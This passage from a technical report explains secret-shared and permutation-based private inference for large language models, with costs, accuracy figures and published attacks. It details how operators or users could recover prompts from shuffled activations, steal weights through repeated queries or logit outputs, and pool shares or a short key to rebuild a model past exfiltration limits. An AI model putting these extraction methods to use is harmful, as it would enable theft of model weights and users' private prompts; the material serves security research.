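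The servers must finish checking before they reveal any output to the user. This is awkward for a chatbot that shows its answer word by word, because each word is an output. The servers must either check each word before releasing it or hold back the whole answer until the checks finish. If they released words as they went and checked only at the end, a cheating operator with a user account would already have seen the words altered by its tampering.

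Some protocols guarantee an answer even after a server has cheated, which can expose hidden weights. Boyle and colleagues offer such a version. When a server's proof fails, the servers use their recorded messages to find one that must be honest, given that at most one is corrupt. Every party then sends its unprotected inputs to that server, which computes the result alone. In confidential serving, that server's operator would receive the complete weights. A malicious operator could trigger this deliberately by submitting a bad proof. The usual definition of security does not count this disclosure as a breach, because it restricts only what the corrupt server learns.

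*MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2020) objects to this definition. It argues that a party that is honest today may be corrupted later, and that few people would want to reveal a bank password even to a friend. Its stricter definition also requires a simulator for what honest parties see. The paper proves that with m parties, of which t are malicious and h are honest but curious, every function can be computed with a guaranteed answer only if 2t + h is less than m. Three servers with one malicious and one curious operator don't meet this bound, since 2 + 1 = 3, but four servers would.

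The impossibility proof uses three parties, A, B and C. For a suitably chosen function, any protocol reaches a point where A and B together can recover the result more reliably than B and C can. If A stops at that point and later sends B everything it has, B can learn a result that C cannot. This rules out a general method for three servers, but it does not show that the guarantee is impossible for a language model.

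A malicious operator can also leak data by sending its own shares to an honest one. In the three-server system, the recipient could then reconstruct the weights without having asked for the shares. Checks on multiplication do not prevent this, and it counts as collusion just as much as a deliberate exchange between two corrupt servers. The honest operator could promise to delete the message, but Alon and colleagues consider reliable deletion unrealistic in many settings. Melissaris, Ravi and Yakoubov (2022) distinguish weak and strong forms of the stricter definition. The weak form covers only the honest parties' records, while the strong form covers them together with the attacker's, which is closer to the worry that operators might later pool what they hold.

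A weight owner should therefore prefer a system that stops, because a user can resend a request but the owner cannot take back weights that an operator has already seen.

### What the servers can still see

The weights and the prompt stay secret, but the servers have to be given the model's architecture and the size of each layer to run it. Much of this could be inferred from the traffic anyway. For example, a server that sends 8,192 numbers per word for one matrix multiplication is handling a layer with 8,192 outputs. The protocol therefore offers little protection for a model design that its owner considers a trade secret.

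The operators also see the length of the prompt, because longer prompts involve more numbers, and the length of the answer, because each new word or word part requires another run of the model. They see when requests arrive and how long the user pauses between them. A very short reply to a long prompt may be a refusal, and a standard form may have a recognisable length. Padding prompts to fixed sizes hides some of this but increases traffic. If a user's device pads a prompt of 300 word parts to 512, the matrix multiplications generate about 70 per cent more traffic. Some faster systems also deliberately reveal intermediate values, which the simulation argument above does not cover.

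### Copying a model through its answers

A simulation proof compares the real system with an imaginary one in which a trustworthy party runs the model and gives the user only the answer. The proof shows that the three servers reveal no more than that party would. A user can still learn about the weights from the answers, which the trustworthy party would also give out.

A user can learn about a model's last layer from the scores it outputs. Suppose the layer turns a list of 8,192 numbers into scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word parts. Every list of scores is then a combination of the same 8,192 columns of weights. A user who collects slightly more than 8,192 lists of scores can count the independent columns, which gives the model's width. The user can also recover the columns, but mixed together in an unknown way.

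In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method to extract the last layer of two older OpenAI models in this form for less than 20 dollars. They relied on information about scores that OpenAI's interface gave customers. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces revealed. A three-server system could allow the attack again if it sent the full list of scores to the user's device to choose the next word. The servers can avoid this by choosing the word on shares, though this takes extra steps. Even a successful attack would recover only about 1 per cent of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model with these dimensions.

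Distillation, which trains a new model on the answers, needs only their text, not the scores, and secret sharing may make it harder to stop. A company that can read prompts can look for the repetitive patterns of someone collecting training data, while operators who see only shares can use only account details, timing and volume. The servers could run a second model on the secret-shared prompts to detect such patterns and reveal only its result, but they would have to run this extra computation on every request.

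## How does a whole language model run this way, and what does it cost?

Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers all have much the same structure. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model that researchers often use for tests, has about 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes in one list per token and produces a new list of the same length for each token.

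### Cheap and expensive steps in a layer

A layer first normalises each list, rescaling its numbers to keep them within a normal range. It then multiplies the list by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. In the attention step, the model multiplies a token's query by its own key and those of earlier tokens, which gives a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the model mixes the values in those proportions. After multiplying by another weight matrix and normalising again, the layer multiplies the list by a matrix that lengthens it, applies a curved function such as GELU or SiLU to every number, and multiplies by a further matrix that restores the original length.

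| Step | Arithmetic | Cost on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a layer's result to its input | Sums | None, because it needs no messages |
| Multiplying by weight matrices | Products and sums | Low: one round and one number sent per output |
| Multiplying queries by keys | Products and sums | Low per score, but the number of scores grows with the square of the text length |
| Rounding after each product | Dropping the last bits | Moderate, and very frequent |
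| Normalisation | One over a square root | High, but only once per list |
| Softmax | Maximum, exponentials, division | High |
| GELU or SiLU | Comparisons and powers | High |

On an ordinary machine, matrix products take up most of the time. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems for running transformers on hidden data and report that the curved functions account for most of the overhead there. When Dong and colleagues measured PUMA on a table of 128 by 2,048 numbers, GELU generated 113 megabytes of traffic, softmax 90 and normalisation 16. GELU's traffic works out to about 430 bytes per number, whereas a server sends eight bytes for each output of a matrix product.

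### Rounding a hidden number

A small example shows why the servers cannot just round each share after a multiplication. In a ring of 1,024 numbers where fractions are stored as multiples of one sixteenth, 1.5 is stored as 24 and 0.5 as 8, and multiplying the stored values gives 192. The servers need to divide that by 16 to get 12, which represents 0.75.

If the shares of 192 are 500, 700 and 16, dividing each by 16 and dropping the remainders gives 31, 43 and 1, which add up to 75 instead of 12. Most of the error comes from the wraparound. The original shares add up to 1,216, which is 1,024 too much, and a sixteenth of 1,024 is 64.

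One common remedy uses a random number that the servers prepare in advance. They hold shares of the number and shares of the same number divided by 16 and rounded down. If the random number is 100, the divided version is 6. The servers use their shares to subtract the 100 from the 192, then reveal the difference, 92. This leaks nothing, because no server knows the 100 and they never use it again. Each server divides 92 by 16 and rounds down to 5. Adding this to the shares of 6 gives shares of 11.

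The answer is one unit too low because both divisions dropped a remainder. PUMA's rounding step can also be off by one unit, but with 18 binary digits after the point, one unit is about four millionths. A much larger error occurs if the opened difference wraps around, so the ring has to be far larger than the numbers the model normally produces.

### Comparing two hidden numbers

Softmax needs the largest of a set of scores, and GELU behaves differently for large and small inputs, so the servers must tell which of two hidden numbers is smaller. They subtract one from the other and look at the sign. In a ring of 16, 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so the top binary digit is 1 exactly when a number is negative.

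The earlier example had an input of 3 with shares 7, 2 and 10, and a weight of 5 with shares 9, 14 and 14. Subtracting the weight from the input gives shares of 14, 4 and 12, which are 1110, 0100 and 1100 in binary. The hidden difference is 14, or −2, so its top digit is 1, but the top digits of the shares are 1, 0 and 1, which on their own would give 0. The lower digits carry a 1 into the top position, and no server can compute that carry because none has all three shares.

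The servers therefore convert the shares into hidden bits and do the addition under the protocol:

1. They treat each share as a new secret made of bits. Servers 1 and 3 both know the 14, so they use 1110 as one share of that secret, and all the servers set its other two shares to zero. They do the same for the 4 and the 12, without exchanging any messages.
2. They reduce the three binary numbers to two. In each column, XOR gives the digit that stays, and the majority of the three digits gives the digit to carry. Here the digits that stay are 0110 and the carries are 1100, which move one place to the left and become 1000. XOR is free, and the majority takes one AND per column, so this step needs one round.
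3. They add the two remaining numbers, 0110 and 1000, to get 1110. Passing the carry along one column at a time would take dozens of rounds for 64-bit numbers. By combining neighbouring columns into pairs, then fours, then eights, the servers can finish in about six.
4. They keep the top bit, which is 1, and discard the rest. The input is smaller than the weight.

The servers never reconstruct this bit, b. They use it to select the larger of the two numbers by computing b × weight + (1 − b) × input, with the result still in shares.

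*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) puts circuits of this kind at three AND gates per bit, or 192 for a 64-bit number. With the basic protocol, each server sends 24 bytes for one comparison, three times as much as for a product, and the comparison takes about seven rounds instead of one. The servers can also multiply by a whole row of weights with the communication needed for a single product, while each comparison handles only one pair of numbers.

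### Replacing curves with polynomials

GELU has no exact formula in terms of additions and multiplications. Below −4 it is almost zero, though, and above 3 it is almost equal to its input. Dong and colleagues use those values at the two ends and fit polynomials in between. From −1.95 to 3 the formula is approximately

0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085,

and a cubic covers the stretch from −4 to −1.95. For x = 1, the formula gives 0.833, while the true value is 0.841. The average error over the whole curve is below 0.003.

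The servers evaluate both polynomials for every input, make three comparisons, and multiply each piece by a hidden 0 or 1 so that only the right one remains. If they evaluated only the piece that applies, as an ordinary program would, they would learn roughly how large the input is. PUMA handles SiLU, the similar curve used in LLaMA-7B, in the same way with different coefficients.

Softmax takes three stages. The servers first find the largest score and subtract it from all the scores, so that none is above zero. With 512 scores, this takes 511 comparisons in nine successive levels, like a knockout tournament. They then compute the exponential of each score. PUMA sets the exponential to zero for scores below −14. For the rest, it divides the score by 32, adds 1 and squares the result five times. A score of −1 gives 0.96875 before squaring and 0.362 after, close to the true exponential of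 0.368. Finally, the servers divide each exponential by the total. Because division takes more work than multiplication, they compute one over the total once and multiply every exponential by it. With these changes, softmax used 76 per cent less traffic than the default method in the software PUMA is built on.

Looking up the first list of numbers for each token is also slow. The servers compare each hidden token with every vocabulary entry, which took 7.9 seconds for 128 tokens with BERT's vocabulary (BERT is an older model that classifies text). The lookup happens once per run rather than in every layer. Some other systems leave part of the work to the user's device.

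### Looking up the answer in a table

Evaluating polynomials takes more work when the servers must also check each other, because they must check every multiplication. Mosformer, which protects against one malicious server, therefore looks up many values in public tables while hiding the input's position in them.

For example, the public table might have eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the hidden input might be 5. One server picks a random position, say 2, and prepares a row of eight numbers with a 1 at position 2 and zeros elsewhere. It splits the row into secret shares for the other two servers, so that neither can see where the 1 is. Those two reveal to each other the difference between the input and the random position, which is 3, and shift their shares of the row by three places. This moves the hidden 1 to position 5. Each server then multiplies its share by the table, entry by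 entry, and adds up the results to get a share of entry 5. The two servers exchange messages only to reveal the 3, which gives away nothing about the input without the 2.

In practice, the preparing server sends short keys that the others expand into rows. A malicious server might put a wrong number in a row, so Cheng and colleagues use keys that the recipients can check. The servers also rotate roles and check the final result for tampering.

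The same device speeds up comparisons. For each bit position, the servers compute a number that is zero only if the two inputs first differ there and the first input is smaller. For 3 and 5, these numbers are 1, 0, 3 and 3; for 7 and 5, they are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The servers then use hidden rows to test all the positions for a zero at once. A comparison takes 18 rounds regardless of the numbers' length. On a local network, a million comparisons took 2.0 seconds and 114 megabytes, compared with 5.1 seconds and 442 megabytes for Falcon, an earlier system that also protects against a malicious server.

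Tables have to be small to be practical. A table of the reciprocals of every 32-bit number would need more than four billion entries, so Mosformer first scales the input into the range from 1/256 to 1, where fewer than 4,096 entries are enough. It also switches to smaller rings for some steps, using 64 bits for matrix products, 32 for softmax and 16 for GELU. This reduced running time by 30 per cent and traffic by 25 per cent.

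### What happens to accuracy

The approximations do little measurable harm. With PUMA, three BERT-type models scored within 0.011 of their normal results on three language tests. For LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues measured a perplexity (how badly a model predicts real text) of 14.528 on shares and 14.593 in normal use, a difference too small to matter. In one example, both versions produced the same text for more than 20 tokens.

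The perplexity test covered 50 passages, and the model predicted a single token for each, so the test gives little evidence about long answers, where one changed token can alter everything that follows.

Mosformer's test scores fell by less than 1 per cent with a single ring size, and by up to 2.4 per cent with the smaller rings. Cheng and colleagues report that an earlier system, MPCFormer, lost over 5 per cent because it used cruder substitutions, replacing GELU with simple formulas, and that its developers had to retrain the model to recover. Cheng and colleagues consider retraining unrealistic in many settings because it requires unprotected data. That objection is weaker in confidential serving, where the weight owner still has the original model and can retrain it before splitting the weights.

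### PUMA's measured speed

Dong and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, first posted PUMA in July 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. It assumes three semi-honest servers. To run LLaMA-7B, the team rented three Alibaba Cloud machines, each with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. The machines were effectively side by side, connected by a network with a bandwidth of 20 gigabits a second and a round-trip time of 0.15 milliseconds.

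| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Time (seconds) | Traffic (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122.0 | 0.907 |
| 8 | 1 | 200.5 | 1.794 |
| 8 | 2 | 364.5 | 3.857 |

The second answer token added 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes, more traffic than the eight-token prompt and the first token together. The servers apparently processed the whole text again. An ordinary service stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes only the newest token, and three servers could store those keys and values as shares. A straight line through the two single-token runs gives a fixed time of about 43 seconds plus 20 seconds per token processed. On that basis, a version of PUMA with stored keys and values might produce about one token a minute.

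Most of the 200 seconds must have gone to computation and software overhead. At 20 gigabits a second, sending 1.794 gigabytes takes 0.7 seconds, and even 10,000 rounds would add only 1.5 seconds. Distant servers would spend much more of their time waiting for messages. PUMA ran on general-purpose processors, and its developers think that graphics processors (GPUs) and lower-precision numbers could bring secure inference down to seconds.

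The third server saves a lot of time. Dong and colleagues report that BumbleBee, which needs only two parties, takes more than 13 minutes to produce one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA-7B. BumbleBee relies heavily on homomorphic encryption for its matrix products.

### The price of guarding against a malicious server

Cheng and colleagues tested Mosformer on three small models: the original 2017 transformer, BERT-base and GPT2-base. BERT-base and GPT2-base each have a little over 100 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as LLaMA-7B. On the original transformer, Mosformer took 18.2 seconds and sent 1.48 gigabytes, while Privformer, a system with the same security assumptions, took 95.5 seconds and sent 6.41 gigabytes. These results account for the reported gains of up to 5.3 times in speed and 4.3 times in traffic. The team had to rebuild Privformer from its description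 because its code was unavailable, so the original Privformer might perform differently.

Those times leave out preparation. The servers must create the keys for the hidden rows before a request arrives, and for larger models this takes longer than answering it. The figures below are for GPT2-base with a 64-token prompt on a fast local network. They include Ditto, another three-server system, which uses lower-precision numbers and needs retraining.

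| System | Protects against | Answering (seconds) | Preparation (seconds) | Total traffic (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Semi-honest server | 38.3 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Ditto | Semi-honest server | 29.4 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Mosformer, without checks | Semi-honest server | 5.7 | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Mosformer | Malicious server | 17.4 | 54.8 | 36.7 |

With preparation included, Mosformer takes 72 seconds, nearly twice as long as PUMA, and sends almost five times as much data. A service that is quiet at night could do the preparation then, but a service that is busy around the clock would gain little from preparing in advance, because it would have to prepare for new requests while answering others. The comparison is approximate, since the PUMA and Ditto figures are taken from their own papers and were measured on different machines.

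Checking roughly triples Mosformer's answering time, from 5.7 to 17.4 seconds. That is a moderate slowdown, given that checking prevents an operator from secretly rewriting answers. Model size is the larger obstacle, and Cheng and colleagues themselves conclude that running modern large language models this way remains impractical.

### Faster methods in 2026

Some recent speed-ups come from studying language models rather than from new cryptography. A few numbers inside a model are far larger than the rest, and every approximation has to cover the full range. Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, found that in Llama2-7B these outliers appear where certain tokens first occur, such as a full stop, a line break or the marker that opens a text. They put those tokens in front of every prompt, which confines the outliers to the added tokens and keeps all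 other values in a much narrower range. They also found that the largest attention score is usually in one of a few predictable positions, so softmax can compare four scores instead of all of them.

The system has two parties, the user and the model provider, and a trusted dealer that supplies random numbers to both. On two A100 GPUs, producing one token from a 512-token prompt with Llama2-7B took 194 seconds and 261 gigabytes of traffic, down from 429 seconds and 702 gigabytes with CrypTen, an earlier system. Softmax accounted for 375 of CrypTen's 702 gigabytes because the number of attention scores grows quickly with prompt length. The model's perplexity rose only from 5.55 to 5.58. The system still depends on non-collusion, because a dealer that shared its random numbers with one party would expose the other's secrets.

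*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of parties and protects against malicious ones. Its reported running times are up to 18.9 times shorter than those of earlier systems, with up to 103 times less traffic. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties instead of its square, so going from three servers to six would double it rather than quadruple it. Trust could therefore be spread over more operators with a smaller increase in traffic. These gains are relative to other general-purpose systems and do not translate directly into seconds per token.

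Other work uses keys prepared in advance, much as Mosformer does. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server design on GPUs, answers a BERT-large request in about a quarter less time than SIGMA, an earlier system of the same type. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) combines a protected hardware module with GPUs and estimates 52 seconds of checked matrix multiplication for each Llama2-7B request. The module handles the curved functions in about seven seconds, so the usual bottleneck changes again, and the matrix products, which all need checking, take the most time.

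The published speeds are hard to rank. Das and colleagues compared every pair of their 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had directly comparable results. Every reported speed-up coincided with another change, such as in the model, the hardware or the overheads that the developers counted. Only four of the systems clearly protected against malicious parties. Tests on large models are also rare. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT.

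### How far this is from ordinary serving

*SpliTEE* (2026) gives a rough idea of normal speeds. Generating 800 tokens with a model of 3 to 4 billion weights took up to 83 seconds on a general-purpose processor with hardware protection, or about a tenth of a second per token. An unprotected GPU was about 14 times as fast on average, taking less than a hundredth of a second per token. If a model with 7 billion weights takes twice as long per token, PUMA's 164 seconds for each additional token is around 800 times as long as the processor would take and 11,000 times as long as the GPU would. At PUMA's rate, an answer of 300 tokens would take nearly 14 hours.

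The gap grows with model size. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) to run under cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. SIGMA reached that size in 2024, and no later system in their audit exceeded it. For a model of about 70 billion weights, they project minutes to hours per token and terabytes of traffic for the initial setup. Scaling PUMA's 200 seconds in proportion to model size gives about 33 minutes, within that range. Some current models have more than a trillion weights.

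Better engineering could remove much of the delay, because PUMA's computation took much longer than its communication. Network traffic would then limit the speed. PUMA sent about 0.23 gigabytes for each token it processed, so a model ten times as large might need 2.3 gigabytes. The same network could carry that in about a second, which is slow but usable for one person. Serving that larger model to 1,000 users at ten tokens a second each would require 23 terabytes of traffic every second.

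Memory grows in proportion to the number of weights, reaching 16 terabytes per server for a trillion weights. Many of the largest models normally reduce computation by using only a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token. This saves less when the model runs on shares, because the choice of experts depends on the prompt and must be hidden. The servers must either run every expert or use an additional protocol to conceal which ones they ran. Zhao and Fang tested one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, and needed 668 seconds and 985 gigabytes for a single token from a 512-token prompt.

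With this overhead, full secret sharing can still be practical for some small models and for jobs that can wait, such as classifying a confidential document overnight. It is thousands of times too slow for a conversation with a frontier model, so some designers let the servers see some of the intermediate values.

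## Can some intermediate values be revealed to save time?

Softmax, GELU and normalisation are slow to compute on shares, but a computer that could read the numbers would finish them almost instantly. Several systems therefore use shares only for the matrix products. For the other steps, they reveal the intermediate values in disguised form to one party, which computes on them directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that this makes transformers run tens of times faster, because even a complicated function then takes only two rounds of communication.

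### Shuffled values in PermLLM

The usual way to disguise the revealed values is a permutation, or random reordering. GELU treats each number separately, so the party applying it doesn't need to know their original order. If the hidden list is 0.5, −1 and 2, a party might receive 2, 0.5 and −1 and return 1.95, 0.35 and −0.16. Putting these results back in order gives the right answer. Softmax and normalisation use the whole list at once, but they also work on shuffled numbers because their calculations don't depend on the order.

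Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *PermLLM* on this idea. The model provider and the user hold shares of the intermediate values, and a third party prepares random numbers for them in advance. At each non-linear step, the provider chooses a permutation. The user's device receives the shuffled values, applies the function and splits the results back into shares. For GELU on 100,000 numbers, this took three rounds, while PUMA took about 200 and sent roughly 150 times as much traffic. ChatGLM-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, produced a token every three seconds over a simulated connection like that between Tokyo and Osaka. PUMA took 164 seconds per additional token with a model of similar size on a faster network.

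PermLLM also depends on non-collusion, because the third party knows the permutations and could help the user undo them.

### Shuffled weights in STIP

STIP's three parties are a model developer, a cloud company's server and the user, rather than three servers holding shares. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) describes how the developer reorders the rows and columns of the weight matrices and sends the result to the server. The user receives the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, along with one permutation for the input and another for the output. The user's device looks up the lists, applies the input permutation and sends the result to the server, which runs ordinary software. The reorderings in neighbouring layers cancel out, so the answer is exact once the device undoes the output permutation.

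*STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is almost as fast as normal serving because one server does nearly all the work on ordinary numbers. The paper reports a three-month trial in which a 70-billion-weight chatbot processed more than 100 million tokens at about a tenth of a second each, 12 per cent slower than without protection. It also reports no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence because an operator could copy the data and analyse it elsewhere without anyone noticing.

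The developer and the server must not collude, because the developer knows the permutations and the server receives the shuffled prompts. Yuan and colleagues concede that this arrangement does not perfectly suit cloud companies that develop their own models.

### Why the number of permutations is a poor measure of safety

Both teams argue that nobody could guess the right order. A list of 4,096 numbers can be arranged in 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 ways, a number with about 13,000 digits.

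An attacker can identify the word without guessing the order, though, because shuffling leaves the numbers unchanged. Suppose the word "cat" produces the list 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, and "dog" produces 0.5, −0.9 and 0.1. An operator who sees 0.8, 0.3 and −1.2 can sort all three lists and find that the shuffled one matches "cat". A longer list has far more possible orders, which makes guessing harder, but it also makes matching more reliable because two words are less likely to produce the same set of numbers.

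STIP's developers also argue from distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. In their tests, it averaged only 0.062 between the original and shuffled weights of a GPT-2 model. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that this measure does not track how well someone can reconstruct the original, since a pair of variables with a lower distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct than a pair with a higher one. The formula also treats each token separately, while a transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones.

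### Recovering prompts by matching

The attack by Thomas and colleagues uses this mixing. Most language models process text in one direction, so the values for the third token depend only on the first three tokens. The attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through the model and looks for the one whose sorted values match a list in the record. The attacker then fixes that token and tries every possible second token, then every possible third, and so on. Shuffling the order of the lists doesn't help much, because only one of them can match at each step.

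For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, this takes at most 12.8 million trials, whereas testing every possible prompt would take 256,000⁵⁰. A language model can suggest likely next tokens, which reduces the search to about 100 candidates per token and the total time to about two minutes. The attacker accepts close matches because processors round slightly differently from run to run.

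Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using values from six depths in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of the prompts exactly, even with the numbers in each list shuffled and the lists out of order.

The attacker needs the model's weights, or a reordered copy that works the same way. STIP's server has such a copy, except for the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Many models reuse that table as their last weight matrix, which the server has in reordered form. For other models, the server could collect the lists from repeated requests. Thomas and colleagues make the same argument against Centaur, a related system that adds secret sharing between the developer and the server. They also count PermLLM as broken, but this is less convincing for the published version, in which the user, who wrote the prompt,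 sees the shuffled values.

An attacker may be able to recover a prompt without the weights if the values are not shuffled. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, studied services that place different layers on different operators' machines. An operator can submit its own prompts, record the values that reach its machine, and train a model to turn those values back into text. Two of their attacks recovered more than 90 per cent of the text, and a third, under tighter constraints, typically recovered more than half.

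Random noise offers some protection. When Thomas and colleagues combined shuffling with a small amount of noise, the overlap between the recovered and original prompts fell to 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match, and Gemma performed as well as before. Ten times as much noise reduced Gemma's performance to 6 per cent of normal. The researchers caution that a stronger version of the attack might still succeed against the smaller amount of noise.

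### Splitting the prompt by token

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, gives each operator unshuffled values for only some of the tokens. An operator that sees the values for tokens 3, 5 and 10 cannot identify the first token separately. It has to test combinations of the first three tokens, and with a vocabulary of 256,000 there are about 17 quadrillion of them. A language model can rank the combinations by likelihood, so the real search would be shorter.

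Cascade is up to 100 times as fast as cryptographic methods and uses less than 1/150 of the traffic. It resisted an extended version of the matching attack and earlier attacks that train a model to reconstruct text, but only for certain ways of dividing up the tokens. Its security is statistical, so it depends on how hard the search is in practice. It also doesn't protect the owner's weights from the operators, because every operator has the complete set.

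### Recovering weights from inputs and outputs

STIP's server has a working model from the start, because reordered weights compute the same function as the originals. It lacks only the table and permutations that users receive, and it could get those by posing as a user. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and in their test a simple linear fit defeated protection by permutation alone. The 2026 version therefore puts the table lookup and three other small steps in a TEE, and multiplies each token's list by a fresh random number. Preventing the cloud company from using the model then depends mainly on this protected hardware.

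*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that the shuffling fails completely if the original weights are public, because the server can compare its reordered weights with the public ones and work out the permutations. A privately adapted version of a public model may be little safer, because adaptation often changes the weights only slightly. Both services that prompted STIP's design, a campus chatbot and a car assistant, were adaptations of this kind.

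In PermLLM, the user sees shuffled values but no weights. Without the shuffling, finding the weights would be a matter of school algebra. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by hidden weights a and b and adds the results. The inputs 1 and 2 give 8, and the inputs 2 and 1 give 7:

a + 2b = 8
2a + b = 7

The only solution is a = 2 and b = 3. Determining the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 independent examples, and the same examples work for all of its outputs.

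A new shuffle for every query disrupts this. If the user's device receives the first pair of inputs in reverse order and the second unchanged, both pairs look like 2 and 1. The equations become 2a + b = 8 and 2a + b = 7, which contradict each other.

Li and colleagues get around the shuffling by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Rounding on shares is randomly off by one unit, so the intermediate values differ slightly each time. In an exaggerated example, the inputs are 1 and 2 on one run and 1 and 2.01 on the next, and the output rises from 8 to 8.03. The attacker can match 2.01 to 2 in any order. The output rose by 0.03 when that input rose by 0.01, so its weight is 3, and the other input's weight must be 2. The attacker never learns the original order, but the stolen weights work just as well if neighbouring layers use matching orders.

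The attack therefore recovers weights, not prompts. Li and colleagues direct it at the shuffling defence in general, which they find in PermLLM, STIP, Centaur and an earlier system called PP-Stream. They tested it on two small models, using 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and just over 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimate that stealing either model's weights would cost less than a dollar at ordinary commercial prices.

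| Perplexity | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| **Stolen copy** | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| **Copy after at most six minutes of extra training** | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the retrained copies are almost as good as the originals.

Stealing a large model would be harder. Li and colleagues used 16 queries for every number in the model's widest list, because such tiny differences amplify numerical errors. A model whose widest lists have 16,384 numbers would need about 262,000 queries, or nine days at PermLLM's three seconds per query. That is still feasible, but the stolen weights become less accurate as models grow. PermLLM also computes the matrix products inside the attention step on shares. Under that condition, the attack recovered the combined weights for values and outputs but not those for queries and keys, so the experiments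 did not show that a complete model can be stolen from PermLLM itself.

A provider would have trouble noticing the attack from the prompts because it sees only shares of them. On an ordinary service, thousands of identical requests would stand out. Li and colleagues suggest computing normalisation on shares as well, which adds little delay and prevents the attacker from seeing both the input and the output of the same weight matrix. This blocks the attack, but they do not test the defence against others.

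### When disclosure is defensible

With full sharing, the values a single server records have the same probability distribution whatever the weights and prompt are, so no future method of matching or solving equations can extract the weights or prompt from them. Disguised values contain information about the weights and prompt, and the disguise works only until someone finds a way to use that information. An operator or user can store the values until then. The risk is greater for the weights than for any one prompt, because every query adds more equations about the same weights.

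Revealing intermediate values is easiest to defend when the party that sees them could have calculated them anyway. If a model's weights are public, the user's device can safely read every intermediate value for its own prompt, even without shuffling. The servers can do the matrix products on shares of the prompt, and the device can do the rest. Nobody would learn anything new, but the device and servers would have to exchange data at every layer, which adds delay. Users who cannot accept that delay might choose Cascade, or shuffling with noise, for prompts that will not stay sensitive for long.

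The case for revealing shuffled values is much narrower when the weights are closed. An owner might accept it for a cheap model that it plans to replace within months, if normalisation is still computed on secret shares and the owner limits each customer's queries. A frontier developer would be risking a far more valuable model on shuffling that has only withstood known attacks.

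## What happens when two of the three servers share what they hold?

With full secret sharing, a single server learns nothing from the numbers it handles. Two servers that pool their data have all three shares of every weight, so they can reconstruct the weights directly.

### Rebuilding the weights

In the running example, the weight 5 has the shares 9, 14 and 14. Server 1 holds the 9 and one 14, and server 2 holds both 14s. If server 1's operator obtains the missing 14 from server 2, it can add 9 + 14 + 14 to get 37, which is 5 modulo 16. Any two servers can recover the weight this way, and they can recover the hidden input by adding its shares.

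Recovering a full model takes longer only because it is larger. For 70 billion weights, the three sets of shares come to 1.68 terabytes, which a machine reading two gigabytes a second can process in 14 minutes. Dividing each sum by 2¹⁸ turns it from a whole number back into a fraction. The operators already know the architecture, so they can then run the model on ordinary hardware, thousands of times faster than the service they took it from.

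Someone can combine two servers' shares outside the protocol. The servers still exchange the same messages and users still receive the same answers, so neither the third operator nor the weight owner sees anything unusual. The servers don't even need to be running, because the shares can come from a backup of one and a discarded disk from another. An operator can delete its shares of a prompt after answering it, but it must keep its shares of the weights for as long as it serves the model. Once someone has added the weight shares together, the owner can't make the weights secret again.

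The two servers may need to exchange only a short key. To reduce the amount of data sent, the owner can generate two of the three sets of shares from short keys and send only the third set in full, to servers 2 and 3. Any pair of servers includes at least one of those two, and that server lacks only one set, which its partner can generate from a key. A 16-byte key is 32 characters in hexadecimal, so an employee could copy it onto paper. Limits on outgoing traffic, which laboratories use to slow the theft of weights, would not stop this.

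The owner can prevent that shortcut by sending every set in full and destroying the keys. One set is 560 gigabytes, but if all the weights lie between −2 and 2, the lowest 20 of each share's 64 bits are enough to recover them. Those bits total 175 gigabytes, which would take about two days to copy at one megabyte per second.

### Why checks on the servers do not help

Defenses against malicious servers, such as the checks that Cheng and colleagues built into Mosformer, test whether each server has computed its messages correctly. Colluding servers can pass every check, because copying one server's disk to the other does not change any message.

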